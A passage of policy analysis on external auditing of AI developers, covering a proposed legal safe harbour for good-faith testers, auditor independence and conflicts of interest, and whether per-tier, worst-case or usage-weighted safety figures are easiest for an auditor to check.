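Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial motive. The last condition could exclude professional audit firms, which would then need protection through their contracts or a separate rule. Measure 3.5's ban on retaliation helps the evaluators that a signatory selects, but it doesn't clearly protect anyone else who uses the public API.

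An auditor that is chosen and paid by the developer may lose its next contract if it reports embarrassing errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that inspects them. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone financially dependent on the signatory, but it is unclear how much of an auditor's income can come from one client before the auditor counts as dependent.

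### Which reporting rule is easiest to audit?

Per-tier reporting is the easiest to audit because each figure belongs to one configuration. An auditor can take the 2% reported for the API, check its label and rerun the test. An error in one row doesn't affect the others. The auditor could check all the tiers if there were three, or a random sample if there were more.

A worst-case figure is easy to disprove but hard to confirm. Anyone, including an outsider, can disprove it by finding one worse configuration within the stated set. To confirm it, an auditor has to examine the whole set. If a developer hid one unsafe configuration among 120, an auditor who reran 12 at random would have only a 10% chance of picking it.

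Usage-weighted reporting is the hardest to audit, because the auditor has to verify each tier's result and its share of use. Two errors can also cancel out and leave a plausible average. If a law requires a weighted average, it should also require the results and shares for each tier, so that an auditor can check each one separately.
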